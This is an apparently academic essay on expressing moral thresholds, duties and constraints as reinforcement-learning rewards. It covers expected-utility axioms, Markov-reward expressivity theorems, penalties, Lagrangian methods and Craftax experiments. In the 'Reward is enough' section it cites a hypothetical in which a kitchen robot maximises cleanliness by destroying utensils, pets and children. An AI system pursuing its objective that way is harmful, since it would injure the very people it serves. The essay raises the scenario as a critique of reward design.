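A system that maximises average good takes the gamble. An *expected-value threshold*, which requires an average of at least 70, permits all four options. If the designer caps each possible result at 70 before averaging, the gamble scores (70 + 40) ÷ 2 = 55, and a system that maximises the capped average rejects it. A *probability threshold*, which requires a 95 per cent chance of reaching 70, permits every option except the gamble.

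These standards disagree about whether a surplus in one possible outcome makes up for a shortfall in another. Under the expected-value threshold, the 100 units above 70 more than cover the 30 units below it, while under the cap the surplus counts for nothing. If the units are hot meals for tonight's guests, the cap seems right, since spare meals in the lucky case can't feed anyone in the unlucky one. If they are donations to a charity that makes hundreds of similar bets a year, good years can make up for bad ones, and the average is a better guide.

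Capping outcomes is also much stricter under risk than it looks when results are certain. An option's average capped value can reach 70 only if every possible result is at least 70. If a safe option is available, a maximiser will therefore reject anything with the slightest chance of falling short, including the option with a 96 per cent chance of 80. This agrees with Simon's rule that every possible outcome must be satisfactory. If nothing is safe, it minimises the average shortfall, because

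E[min(X, 70)] = 70 − E[max(0, 70 − X)]

where X is the uncertain result and E stands for the average. In practice, hardly anything is completely safe, so exact ties at the top will be rare. With the same possible shortfall, a one-in-a-million risk scores better than a one-in-a-thousand risk, and the system will go on looking for small reductions in risk long after most people would say that it had done enough.

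The small bonus for extra good looks more attractive here. With values of min(x, 70) + 0.01x, the gamble averages 56.05, the certain 70 scores 70.7 and the certain 100 scores 71. The system must choose the certain 100 over the certain 70, so the bonus still removes the permission to stop at 70. But a unit of shortfall below 70 counts 101 times as much as a unit of surplus above it, so the system rejects the gamble at even odds. It will still risk a shortfall if a large surplus is likely enough. A 99 per cent chance of 200 with a 1 per cent chance of 40 averages about 71.7, which beats the certain 100. A designer who wanted the threshold mainly as a safeguard might still accept the bonus.

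Risk also makes the spacing of values below the threshold important. Under the capped value, a certain 60 has a higher expected value than an even chance of 70 or 40, by 60 to 55. Another function might assign 0 to 40, 10 to 60 and 70 to anything at or above the threshold. It ranks these certain results in the same order, but under it the gamble has the higher expected value, by 35 to 10. Lazar hopes to work out what a moral theory implies under uncertainty from its verdicts when the facts are known. Those verdicts establish only that 60 is better than 40. He also has to decide how much better, which the theory may not specify.

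### What expected value requires

Maximising the average of some value is possible only for preferences with a particular structure. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out that structure in the 1940s for what economists call lotteries, which are options with known probabilities for each result. They proved that a single value function, averaged over the possible results, can represent a preference between lotteries if and only if the preference satisfies these axioms:

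- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: A is at least as good as B exactly when a p chance of A and a 1 − p chance of C is at least as good as a p chance of B and a 1 − p chance of C, for any C and any p above 0.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

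The rule "reach 70 with probability 0.95" violates the independence axiom. Let A be a certain result of 70, and let B be a 96 per cent chance of 70 and a 4 per cent chance of 40. The rule permits both, so any assignment of values to results that matches the rule exactly must give A and B the same average value. Now add a 2 per cent chance that the delivery van breaks down, in which case the result is 40 whatever the agent has chosen. The chance of reaching 70 is then 98 per cent with A but only 94.08 per cent with B, so the rule permits A and forbids B. Adding the same risk to both options keeps their average values equal, so no assignment of values to results can reproduce the rule's verdicts in both situations.

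A critic of the probability threshold can add that if the van breaks down, the agent's choice makes no difference, and if it doesn't, she faces the original pair, both of which the rule permits. It is hard to see why a breakdown she can't influence should make B wrong. A defender might reply that people at risk care about their total chance of going without, whatever the source. That concern makes sense for whoever sets safety limits for the whole service, but it is less clearly a reason to condemn one choice within it.

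A designer who only needs the system to act permissibly can avoid the problem. She gives every result of at least 70 a value of 1 and every other result a value of 0, so an option's average value is its chance of reaching 70. If any option has at least a 95 per cent chance, the option with the highest average value does too, so the system chooses permissibly. It still doesn't match the rule exactly, because it has to rank a 99 per cent chance above a 96 per cent chance when the rule permits either.

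Strict priority violates continuity, as the case of a system that must avoid injuring anyone and may consider the number of meals only when two options are equally safe shows. Let A be 100 meals with no injury, B be 70 meals with no injury, and C be 100 meals with one injury. A is better than B, and B is better than C. Continuity requires some probabilistic mixture of A and C to be as good as B. But any chance of injury, even one in a billion, makes the mixture worse than B, and with no chance of injury the mixture is A, which is better than B. The example also gives a reason to doubt strict priority, since every trip by van carries some risk of injury and the system would have to cancel deliveries whenever that was safer.

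Even without risk, a standard utility function cannot always represent a strict priority of one good over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* reports a proof by Gérard Debreu that this is impossible when the goods come in continuously varying amounts. For a short list of outcomes that are certain, a designer can always rank the options and number them in order.

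One might try to get round continuity by using an infinite value. Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, mentions recasting an absolute ban on lying this way, with each agent treating her own lies as infinitely bad. When outcomes are certain, this ranks every lie below every honest act. Under risk, any nonzero chance of lying gives an option an expected value of minus infinity. A system that couldn't rule out lying altogether would then be indifferent between a 1 per cent chance of lying and a 99 per cent chance.

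## What a reward can express over a course of action

A reinforcement learner receives its reward one step at a time, so a designer with a standard for a whole task has to express it through rewards for single steps. This is easy if she already knows what she wants the system to do in every state. She gives 0 for the action she wants and −1 for any other, so a system that follows her policy gets a return of 0, the highest possible. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call the problem "rather trivial" in this form. A suitable reward exists for any policy that is *stationary* (it depends only on the current state) and *deterministic* (it involves no randomness).

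If a standard permits at least one such policy, the designer can achieve selection by rewarding the system for following it. But she has to find the policy herself, and most other permissible policies then count as mistakes under her reward. Bowling and colleagues complain that defining goals by behaviour leaves an intelligent system with little to do except carry out a policy someone else has specified.

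Skalse and Abate give a test for an exact match. The designer must be able to list the acceptable actions for each state, so that a policy is permissible exactly when it always picks from the list. The meal-delivery example passes this test. The robot delivers the 18 meals the shelter needs whether it always goes out or recharges when the battery is low. Both policies send it out with a full battery and differ only when the battery is low. The designer can therefore deduct a point whenever the robot stays in with a full battery and give 0 for everything else. The two permissible policies both score 0, and a robot that never leaves the shelter scores −3.

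### A duty to aid one of two people

Many duties fail the test because what is acceptable now depends on what the agent did earlier. Suppose a robot meets two people who need help, one in the morning and one in the afternoon, and must help at least one of them. Its state records only which meeting it is at. Let h₁ and h₂ be the rewards for helping at the two meetings, and n₁ and n₂ the rewards for not helping.

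| What the helper does | Permissible? | Return | Return with one point per person aided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aids both | Yes | h₁ + γh₂ | 1 + γ |
| Aids only the first | Yes | h₁ + γn₂ | 1 |
| Aids only the second | Yes | n₁ + γh₂ | γ |
| Aids neither | No | n₁ + γn₂ | 0 |

An exact match requires the three permissible policies to have the same return. If aiding both people has the same return as aiding only the first, then h₁ + γh₂ = h₁ + γn₂, so h₂ = n₂. Likewise, if aiding both has the same return as aiding only the second, then h₁ = n₁. The return for aiding neither, n₁ + γn₂, then also equals h₁ + γh₂, so any reward that makes all three permissible policies optimal also makes it optimal to aid no one.

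Abel and colleagues use a case with the same structure, in which every policy is acceptable except the one that takes the second of two actions in both states. They show that a reward can still achieve the looser match, which requires only that each acceptable policy beat every unacceptable one. One point per person aided achieves this for the helper, as the last column shows. But a system that maximises this reward will aid both people, although its duty is to aid one. The designer could instead reward it only for aiding the first person. Aiding both would then tie with aiding only the first, and the system would act permissibly, but it could no longer choose whom to aid.

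The looser match can fail too. Suppose a patient needs exactly one dose of a medicine, and a robot visits twice. Giving no dose is neglect and giving two is an overdose. With h and n now standing for giving and withholding a dose, the returns in the table obey

(both) + (neither) = (only the first) + (only the second)

whatever rewards the designer chooses. If each permissible policy beat each forbidden one, the right-hand side would be larger than the left, which is impossible.

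Abel and colleagues use this pattern to prove their main impossibility theorem, which covers orderings of whole sequences of steps as well as sets and orderings of policies. Changing the discount or how actions lead from state to state doesn't make the pattern expressible as a reward. They also mention a robot on a grid that may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one. Some of the other failures they describe are harmless. For example, two policies that differ only in a state the system can never reach must have the same return from the start, but a designer has little reason to prefer one over the other.

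To find out how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of policies at a time, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no exact match. The looser match succeeded more often, but both kinds of match became rarer as the policies in a set differed more from one another. We can infer little about duties from the percentages, because random sets aren't ethical standards. The decline with variety is more worrying, because a duty with latitude permits very different policies. For example, aiding only the first person and aiding only the second differ at both meetings.

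A designer can at least check whether any reward exactly matches her standard. Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that either constructs such a reward or reports that none exists. It compares the permissible policies with the forbidden ones that differ from them in a single state, and searches for the reward that separates the two groups by the largest gap. For the helper, the only forbidden policy is to neglect both people, and the largest possible gap is zero, so no reward matches the standard. The algorithm is fast relative to the number of permissible policies, but that number can be very large. For example, a duty to aid at least one of twenty people permits 1,048,575 policies.

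### Adding a memory

The helper robot's difficulty disappears if its state also records whether it has already aided someone. The afternoon meeting then becomes two states, one where the robot aided the first person and one where it did not. The designer deducts a point if the robot passes the second person without having aided the first, and gives 0 for everything else. Aiding both people, only the first or only the second has a return of 0, and aiding neither has a return of −γ, so the reward matches the standard exactly. For the medicine, the designer deducts a point for giving a second dose after a first, and for withholding the medicine at the second opportunity if the patient has had none.

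Bowling and colleagues give a general version of this method. If preferences over whole histories satisfy the expected-utility axioms, some utility function u represents them, and the designer can reward each step with the change in u that it produces. Take the yearly duty to give $1,200. If c is what the agent has given so far and x is what she gives now, the reward is

min(c + x, 1,200) − min(c, 1,200)

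Someone who has given $1,150 and gives another $100 earns a reward of 50, and further gifts earn nothing. Over the year, her rewards add up to her total giving or 1,200, whichever is smaller.

Discounting makes early gifts count for more. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9, giving the whole $1,200 in January earns a reward of 1,200, and giving it in December earns about 377. A maximiser would therefore give everything in January, although the duty lets it choose when to give. The designer can restore that choice by assigning the whole reward at the end of the year, so that the same discount applies however the agent spreads its gifts.

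Abel and colleagues are wary of rewards that depend on history, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length. Bowling and colleagues add that a system with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward. A threshold usually requires only a running total, which takes much less memory than a full history. For the shelter, the designer can count meals up to 18 and treat anything higher as 18. With 19 values for the count, two battery levels and three evenings, she has 114 states instead of two. That is a large increase for such a small problem, but she doesn't need a separate state for every sequence of trips.

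Designers can also keep the memory in a *reward machine*, which has a finite number of internal states, changes state according to what has just happened, and determines the current reward. For the helper, the machine needs two states, "nobody aided yet" and "someone aided". Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that reward machines can express everything a Markov reward can and also respond to a finite number of facts about the past. If the learner can see which state the machine is in, the designer has in effect added the remembered fact to the environment's state.

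Subramani and colleagues prove that a very small change in a policy can make only a very small change in the value a reward machine gives it. This limits how well reward machines can represent duties without a deadline. Suppose a helper meets someone every day for ever and must eventually help at least one of them. If it helps each day with a fixed probability above zero, however small, it is certain to help eventually, but if the probability is zero it never will. The duty is therefore met at a probability of one in a billion but not at zero. A reward machine can't separate the two cases so sharply, because as the probability falls, help tends to come later and discounting shrinks its value towards nothing.

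A designer can state this duty in *linear temporal logic*, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually", and rank policies by the probability that they make the statement true. Subramani and colleagues list as a weakness that this language can't put three deterministic policies in strict order when the environment involves no chance. But a standard that only separates permissible policies from forbidden ones needs only two ranks.

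### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues also work out what a preference must be like for a reward to need no memory. Besides the four expected-utility axioms, it must satisfy *temporal γ-indifference*. Let A and B be two possible histories, and let t be a single step that might come before either. The axiom requires

u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

so putting the same step in front of both histories may shrink the difference between them by a factor γ(t), but that factor can't depend on what A and B are. A cap on a duty tends to break this rule, because the value of helping later depends on how much the agent has already done.

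The helper is an exception. Unlike Abel and colleagues, Bowling and colleagues let the discount differ from step to step, so the designer can set it to 0 whenever the robot aids someone and to 1 whenever it doesn't. A reward of one point for aiding a person then matches the helper's standard exactly, even though it doesn't depend on earlier steps. Aiding both people scores 1 + 0 × 1 = 1, aiding only the first scores 1, aiding only the second scores 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, and aiding neither scores 0.

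A serious drawback of this solution is that after the robot aids the first person, nothing it does later affects its return, so it also has no incentive to avoid injuring the second. The solution also fails unless a single step completes the duty. Suppose the robot must aid two people out of three, and u is the number of people it aids, counted up to two. After it has aided one person, aiding one more is worth a full point more than stopping, which requires a discount of 1. But aiding two more is worth no more than aiding one more, which requires a discount of 0. The discount cannot be both, so the designer needs a running count after all.

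### Why a reward can't be flat in only one region

Skalse and Abate study standards that set a level for a policy's *expected* return. They allow several rewards at once, such as one for each guest's meals. Let Jᵢ be a policy's expected return on reward i, and let cᵢ be the level that counts as enough. Two of their rankings are close to standards that philosophers defend:

- *MaxSat* ranks policies by how many of the conditions Jᵢ ≥ cᵢ they satisfy. (The printed formula has the order backwards, but the explanation and the proof make the intention clear.)
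- *ConSat* uses two rewards. Below the level c, it ranks policies by J₁. Among policies with J₁ of at least c, it ranks them by J₂.

If each reward measures one person's welfare, MaxSat applies the sufficientarian headcount rule to expected returns. ConSat gives priority to providing enough, and another goal counts only when a policy does so.

Their first theorem states that if any single Markov reward ranks policies the same way as a rule for combining several rewards, then some weighted sum of those rewards does too. Suppose each of two guests needs 10 meals, and the designer gives their meals equal weight. Then 30 meals for one guest and none for the other scores 30, while 10 meals each scores only 20. Different weights would change how many extra meals for one guest make up for the other's hunger, but some number always would, whereas a standard that sets a minimum for each guest rules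 out such compensation.

Skalse and Abate compare the theorem with one that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that a group's preferences and those of its members all have utility functions, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. He showed that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The parallel gives Roff's comparison of reinforcement learning with utilitarianism more support than the instruction to maximise alone does. If the designer starts with a separate reward for each person and wants one Markov reward that ranks policies by their expected returns, she has to add people's welfare together. She can avoid this by recording more in the state or by not using separate rewards.

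It follows that no Markov reward can rank policies as MaxSat does if at least one of the levels is reached by some policies but not others. A Markov reward can rank policies as ConSat does only when the threshold c makes little difference, which happens if no policy can exceed c on the first reward, if every policy already reaches c, or if both rewards rank all policies in the same way.

The reason is easiest to see in an example. A helper meets one person a day and aids them with probability p. The designer gives h for helping and n for not helping, so the expected return is

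[n + p(h − n)] ÷ (1 − γ)

The return is a straight line when plotted against p. If the standard is that the robot should help at least 60 per cent of the time, and any higher rate is equally acceptable, the line would have to be level between 0.6 and 1. But a straight line that is level over that range is level along its whole length, so h equals n and a robot that never helps gets the same return as one that meets the standard.

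With more states, a policy's expected return is found by multiplying the reward for each action in each state by how often the policy is expected to take that action there, with later occasions discounted, and adding the results. Because this sum is linear in those frequencies, if a standard accepts a policy along with every small change to its frequencies, a reward that gives all of those policies the same expected return must give every other policy that return too.

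ConSat can even rule out selection. Suppose each act of help uses energy, and the robot should use as little as possible while helping at least 60 per cent of the time. It should then help with probability exactly 0.6. But the robot maximises its return by always helping if h is greater than n, and by never helping if h is smaller. If they are equal, every probability is optimal. The easy result about rewarding a known policy doesn't apply, because it covers only policies without randomness. Skalse and Abate make the same point about rock, paper, scissors, where no Markov reward makes playing each move equally often the only optimal policy. A robot that kept count could avoid randomness by helping three people in every five.

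The designer can also leave the threshold outside the reward. Skalse and Abate describe a 2022 result by Shuwa Miura, who counts a policy as acceptable if it keeps the expected return on each of several rewards at or above a set level. Miura shows that this method can express strictly more sets of policies than a Markov reward alone. The helper's duty is a good example. With one point per person aided and no discounting, a minimum of 1 permits all three acceptable policies and excludes neglecting both. (Subramani and colleagues note that Miura's method can't express every set of policies either.)

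But the minimum applies to an average. If the helper flips a coin at each of the two meetings, it aids one person on average and so meets the minimum, yet in a quarter of runs it aids nobody. A designer who wants someone to get help every time should put the threshold on the outcome of each run, which requires memory.

### Capping the total

For a course of action, the counterpart of the single-choice formula min(x, 70) is a cap on the whole return. Capping each step's reward instead changes the standard. With a cap of 6 meals an evening, the robot scores 6 + 4 + 4 = 14 if it always goes out and 6 + 0 + 6 = 12 if it recharges when its battery is low. With a cap of 18 on the total, both policies score 18. Capping each evening therefore penalises recharging, even though recharging delivers more meals.

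Skalse and Abate prove in their second theorem that if two Markov rewards rank all infinite sequences of steps in the same way, and the discount γ is at least 0.5, then one return equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. A designer who changes the rewards for individual steps but keeps the same ranking can therefore change the return only in this way. She can't make a system cautious by giving each extra unit of return less value than the last, as economists do with money.

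The proof uses sequences that mix two kinds of step, and these sequences must be able to produce every return between two extremes. Suppose one kind of step earns 1 and the other earns 0. With γ at 0.5, successive steps can contribute 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and some combination of these adds up to any number from 0 to 2, as with binary digits. With γ at 0.4, no sequence has a return between about 0.67 and 1, because a sequence that earns nothing on the first step can reach at most about 0.67, and one that earns a point on the first step has at least 1. Skalse and Abate don't know whether the theorem needs the condition, but they note that designers nearly always set γ above 0.5, and typically to at least 0.9.

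The theorem doesn't directly cover a cap, which ties returns that the original reward ranks differently. A cap fails for a simpler reason, which applies at any discount above zero. Suppose a second reward gives a for the step that earned 1 and b for the step that earned 0. If the original return of a sequence is G, its new return is

b ÷ (1 − γ) + (a − b)G

If two sequences with different values of G both exceed the cap, they must tie under the new reward. They tie only if a = b, but then every sequence ties, including one that earns nothing. The helper example has the same problem over a shorter period.

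Skalse and Abate mention an exception for environments shaped like a tree, in which each state has only one path leading to it and the rewards stop at the end of each branch. The state then contains the whole history, so the designer can transform the return however she likes. They don't think this helps much in practice, because she would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and her reward would no longer have the same effect in a different one. That is a good objection to writing a separate reward for every branch, but it is much weaker against a running total, because a designer who can count meals can reward the robot for each one up to the eighteenth without knowing the roads, the battery or how the robot will plan its trips.

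### How much the designer has to know

The penalty for staying in with a full battery matched the shelter's standard only because the designer had already worked out which policies deliver 18 meals. If bad weather cuts a low-battery trip from 4 meals to 3, always going out will deliver only 16. The penalty will still give that policy the highest return, because it depends on the robot's actions and not on a count of the meals delivered.

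Abel and colleagues also prove that the same set of acceptable policies can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know where the system will operate may therefore be unable to write its reward in advance.

The problem is worse for comparative thresholds, such as 80 per cent of the best available result, because they depend on what the system could do as well as on what it does. Skalse and Abate call tasks of this kind *modal*. Their example is an instruction to remain able to return to the starting point, whether or not the system ever goes back. A designer can find an ordinary reward that ranks policies correctly in any one environment, but no single ordinary reward does so in every environment unless the dependence on what is possible makes no real difference.

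A comparative threshold also depends on what the system could have done. In a familiar environment, the designer can calculate the best attainable result and use 80 per cent of it as an absolute threshold, but she doesn't know what that level is in a new one. Skalse and Abate sketch a system that would learn how well it could do at various side tasks and use those estimates in its reward. Such a system might estimate the best attainable result itself, but they had not built or tested one.

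Their results on MaxSat and ConSat also depend on requiring an order match. They defend this requirement by arguing that training rarely finds the best possible policy in a complicated environment, so a reward that is correct only about the best policy may be a poor guide to the policies the system actually learns.

The argument is reasonable in general, but it is less convincing for thresholds. MaxSat treats all policies that miss every level as equal, so a reward that matched it perfectly would give a learner with such a policy no sign of progress. A reward of one point per person aided gives the robot better guidance, because if it starts out neglecting both people, any improvement in its return also brings it closer to doing its duty. The mismatch matters only once the robot has done enough, when the reward still favours doing more. Skalse and Abate themselves suggest a smoother form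 of MaxSat that gives partial credit to policies close to a level. It still isn't a weighted sum of expected returns, so a single Markov reward can't reproduce it, but they expect designers could train systems on it by other means.

### Thresholds on chances

Memory cannot help with every threshold. Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of stating an objective by which rankings of policies each can express in every finite environment. Two of them apply a function to an ordinary return. The *inner* version applies the function to each run's return and then averages the results, while the *outer* version averages the returns first and then applies the function.

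An inner version of satisficing caps each possible result before averaging, as in a single risky choice, while an outer version applies a threshold to the expected value. Each can express rankings that the other can't.

The inner version is extremely flexible. Subramani and colleagues prove that, if the designer may use any function at all, it can express every objective that gives each complete run a number and ranks policies by the average. That includes anything she could do by adding memory to a reward. Yet it can't express the objective of making some event happen with a probability of at least 0.5 while treating any higher probability as equally good. If a run with the event has value a and a run without it has value b, a policy that brings the event about with probability p has the value

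b + p(a − b)

which is another straight line. It can't be level from 0.5 to 1 unless it is level from 0 to 0.5 as well. The outer version can express this objective easily, by giving 1 to any policy whose probability is at least 0.5 and 0 to any other.

Therefore, no reward can exactly match a safety rule such as "the chance of an injury must stay below one in a thousand", however much the system remembers. As in a single choice, a penalty for each injury would give the system an incentive to keep lowering the risk after it had satisfied the rule. Most people would welcome the extra caution, but the same incentive could waste effort in a delivery service that only needs to be on time in 95 per cent of cases.

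Subramani and colleagues conclude that no method they studied is both the most expressive and easy to use for training. The most general methods let the designer rank policies in any order, but the researchers suspect that nobody can optimise such rankings efficiently. Some of their results also depend on unrealistic freedom to use functions with arbitrary jumps or to set a separate reward for every possible transition between states. They consider only policies that depend on the current state alone, and say that many but not all of their results extend to policies with memory.

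In the most recent account of these results, *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) treat reward as a kind of language. They argue that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, just as a string of words means nothing until we know what the words refer to. A reward gets its meaning from the preferences between policies that it produces, and different numbers can express the same preferences. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. But if a designer keeps a threshold outside the reward and doubles the rewards but not the threshold, a system that used to stop at 18 meals will stop at 9.

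Abel and Ho also point to 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues on *stock-augmented* decision-making, which gives the system a running total of what it has accumulated. They say this makes it easier to set goals such as keeping a return within a given range. A range has an upper limit as well as a lower one, so this kind of goal suits the case of the patient who needs exactly one dose.

### The "reward is enough" dispute

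The formal results bear on a wider argument about whether a single number can guide all intelligent behaviour. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. The reward hypothesis is a separate claim about what goals are, so someone could accept that every goal has a suitable reward and still doubt that pursuing reward would produce language or social understanding.

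Silver and colleagues write that a single reward can represent goals that involve weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, or risk-seeking or risk-averse attitudes. They acknowledge methods that use several rewards, but regard them as solutions to special cases and prefer the general method of maximising one cumulative reward. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that many aspects of intelligence require several rewards that remain separate. Skalse and Abate describe that reply as qualitative and partly biological, and contrast it with their own mathematical argument.

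Silver and colleagues are right about weighted combinations, though Skalse and Abate's first theorem shows that a Markov reward can't combine expected returns in any other way. Silver and colleagues' claim about risk holds only if the reward can take account of what the system has already accumulated. Such a reward can make the system cautious about its total return, which a Markov reward over the original states can't do. Their definition of reward seems to allow this, since they describe it as a special observation that the system receives. A single number can therefore be enough for a threshold on what happens in each run. For a threshold on an average or a probability, Vamplew and colleagues have the better case, because the designer needs to compare separate quantities with separate levels.

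Silver and colleagues imagine a kitchen robot that learns perception, memory and social skills because they help it maximise cleanliness. Glukhov (2022) objects in *Reward is not enough* that the robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying every source of mess, including the utensils, the pets and the children. Making "clean enough" the goal would remove the robot's incentive to keep cleaning a clean kitchen, but it would not stop the robot from getting rid of the children if that were the easiest way to reach the threshold. Glukhov grants that a designer could write the missing constraints into the reward, but stresses that a person must supply them and recheck them whenever the family gets a new pet or has another child.

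## Encodings that still maximise: penalties, constraints and priority orders

### Penalties

The simplest way to write a constraint into a reward is to subtract a penalty each time the system breaks it. If x is the good that a step does and v is the number of violations it involves, the designer might use

R = x − 1,000v

The learning algorithm stays the same. In *Q-learning*, a standard method, the system keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it will get if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. It repeats four steps:

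1. In state s, take the action with the highest estimate, or occasionally try another one.
2. Observe the reward r and the next state s′.
3. Add r to γ times the highest estimate in s′.
4. Move Q(s, a) a little way towards that sum.

A violation produces a very low r, and over many repetitions the estimates also fall for the earlier actions that led to it.

When results are certain, this reward matches a threshold deontologist's constraint with T set at 1,000. The system commits a violation only if it gains at least 1,000 units of good. A designer can give each kind of wrong its own penalty to get the sliding-scale version.

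The match is worse under risk. A 1 per cent chance of a violation carries an expected penalty of only 10, so the system will accept it for 11 units of good. Over 1,000 such choices, it does 11,000 units of good and commits about ten violations, although it never faced an emergency in which a violation would have averted 1,000 units of harm. Most people accept some trades of this kind, such as sending out a van to deliver meals despite the small risk of killing a pedestrian. But the expected penalty is proportional to the probability of a violation, and a threshold deontologist need not agree that a 1 per cent risk of killing someone is exactly a hundredth as bad as killing them.

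Small benefits can also add up to outweigh the penalty. The system will violate one person's rights to give 1,001 comfortable people one extra unit each, whereas Moore thinks that preventing something horrible justifies more than making comfortable people better off. The designer could cap the total credit for minor benefits below 1,000, but this requires memory of the credit already given. Discounting weakens the penalty further. With γ at 0.9, the penalty for a violation 44 steps away counts for less than 10 today.

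The release point also depends on the units. If the designer switches from counting meals to counting portions, with four portions to a meal, a penalty of 1,000 gives way at 250 meals. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, discuss this problem for a designer who divides her confidence among several moral theories and adds up their scores. A theory scored in millionths of a unit will dominate the sum. One of their solutions divides each theory's scores by how much they typically vary between actions, averaged over the states the system meets. This would make a constraint's release point depend on how often temptation arises. A threshold deontologist has no reason to want the constraint to carry less weight when the system moves to a place with more temptation.

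Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, provide evidence that a penalty deters an act much more when it exceeds what the act is worth to the system. They trained systems to play Craftax, a survival game in which killing a harmless creature such as a cow is an easy way to get food. They estimate that a kill was worth about 2.5 points. Without a penalty, the system killed in 95 per cent of episodes (complete games). A penalty of 1 point per kill, less than a kill was worth, reduced this to 76 per cent. A penalty of 10 points reduced it to about 1 per cent, and the average score fell from 37.1 to 31.8.

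### Constrained decision processes

A designer may know how much of a duty the system should fulfil without knowing what penalty would make it do so. In a *constrained decision process*, she sets the level directly. If J_goal and J_duty are a policy's expected returns on the goal and the duty, the problem is to

maximise J_goal(π) subject to J_duty(π) ≥ d

This suits a duty that is fulfilled once the system reaches d, because the system gets no credit for exceeding d. It also suits a limit on the chance of an injury, which no reward can match exactly.

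The *Lagrangian method* solves such problems by adjusting a weight λ during training. It combines the two returns as

L(π, λ) = J_goal(π) + λ[J_duty(π) − d]

and repeats these steps:

1. Improve the policy for a while, using the goal reward plus λ times the duty reward.
2. Run the policy and estimate its average duty score, D.
3. Replace λ with λ + η(d − D), or with 0 if that is negative. The number η sets the size of the adjustment.

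The weight on the duty therefore rises while the system does less than d and falls when it does more. The designer chooses d and training searches for a weight that achieves it, whereas with a fixed penalty she chooses the size of the penalty and finds out later how many violations result.

Suppose a robot has two policies. Policy A scores 10 on the goal and 0 on the duty, policy B scores 4 on the goal and 10 on the duty, and the robot must average at least 5 on the duty. It can choose between them at random at the start of each run. If it follows B with probability p, it averages 10 − 6p on the goal and 10p on the duty. Meeting the duty requires p to be at least 0.5, and any higher value lowers the goal score, so the best choice is p = 0.5, which averages 7 on the goal and 5 on the duty.

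No weight singles out this mix. A maximiser chooses A if λ is below 0.6 and B if it is above. At exactly 0.6, A scores 10, B scores 4 + 6 = 10, and the mix scores 7 + 3 = 10, so all three tie. With η at 0.01 and λ at 0.58, the robot picks A and gets no duty score, so λ rises by 0.05 to 0.63. It then picks B, scores 10 on the duty, and λ falls back to 0.58. The policies it goes through average (7, 5), but if the designer stops training and keeps the last one, she gets either complete neglect or more of the duty than she asked for. She has to keep the mixture of policies, not just the final weight. (A learner that changes its policy gradually will swing less sharply than this.)

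*Constrained policy optimisation*, which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies the limit within each update. It estimates how small changes to the policy would affect the goal and the duty, then makes the change that helps the goal most while keeping the estimated duty score at or above d. If the policy already falls short, the next update tries to restore the duty. This is meant to keep the system close to the limit throughout training, but the limit still applies to an average.

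### Whether meeting a duty on average is meeting it

The robot that mixes A and B equally neglects its duty completely in half of its runs. Someone who owes a charity $1,200 a year could likewise meet her duty on average by tossing a coin each January and giving either $2,400 or nothing. Most people would say that she fails in the years when she gives nothing, even if the charity receives as much in the long run. The failure is even clearer if her duty is to visit a particular patient, because a second visit to someone else doesn't help the patient she left alone.

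Averages are the right target for some limits. Singh and colleagues give the examples of power and bandwidth budgets, where low use at one time makes up for high use at another. They argue that harm is different, because good conduct in one episode does not undo harm in another.

They therefore tested a reward that applies a limit to each episode. If G is the score in the game and v is the number of violations in the episode, the system maximises the average of

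u = gate(v) × G − v

where the gate is close to 1 when v is at most one and close to 0 when v is two or more. An episode with a game score of 34 is worth about 32.9 after one violation and about −1.9 after two. To train on this, Singh and colleagues rewarded each step with the change in u, as Bowling and colleagues propose for preferences over histories, and let the system see its running totals. They compared the result with a weighted sum and with the Lagrangian method, at similar average game scores.

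| Training method | Average game score | Episodes with any kill | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 point per kill | 35.3 | 76% | 13.8% | 2.20 |
| Average of at most 0.5 kills per episode | 34.3 | 48% | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| At most one kill in each episode | 34.2 | 56% | 0.4% | 1.04 |

With the limit on each episode, the system almost never killed twice, as intended. The running totals don't explain the improvement, because a learner that was given them but maximised a weighted sum did about as badly in its worst episodes as one that wasn't given them.

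But the system that was allowed one kill often made it, and so killed in more episodes than the Lagrangian system. If the duty is not to kill at all, the designer should set the limit at zero. Singh and colleagues found that this almost eliminated killing, with an average game score of 30.9. The ordinary penalty of 10 points prevented killing nearly as well, with a slightly higher score, so the more complicated reward had little advantage for a flat prohibition.

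It was more useful for a standard with an allowance. In another task, the system was allowed to harvest up to eight units of wood, and each further unit counted as a violation. With a limit of one violation per episode, it exceeded the limit in 10 per cent of episodes, compared with 55 per cent for a Lagrangian system with a similar game score. These results come from a single game and three training runs per method, and one of the wood-task runs collapsed.

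### Priority orders

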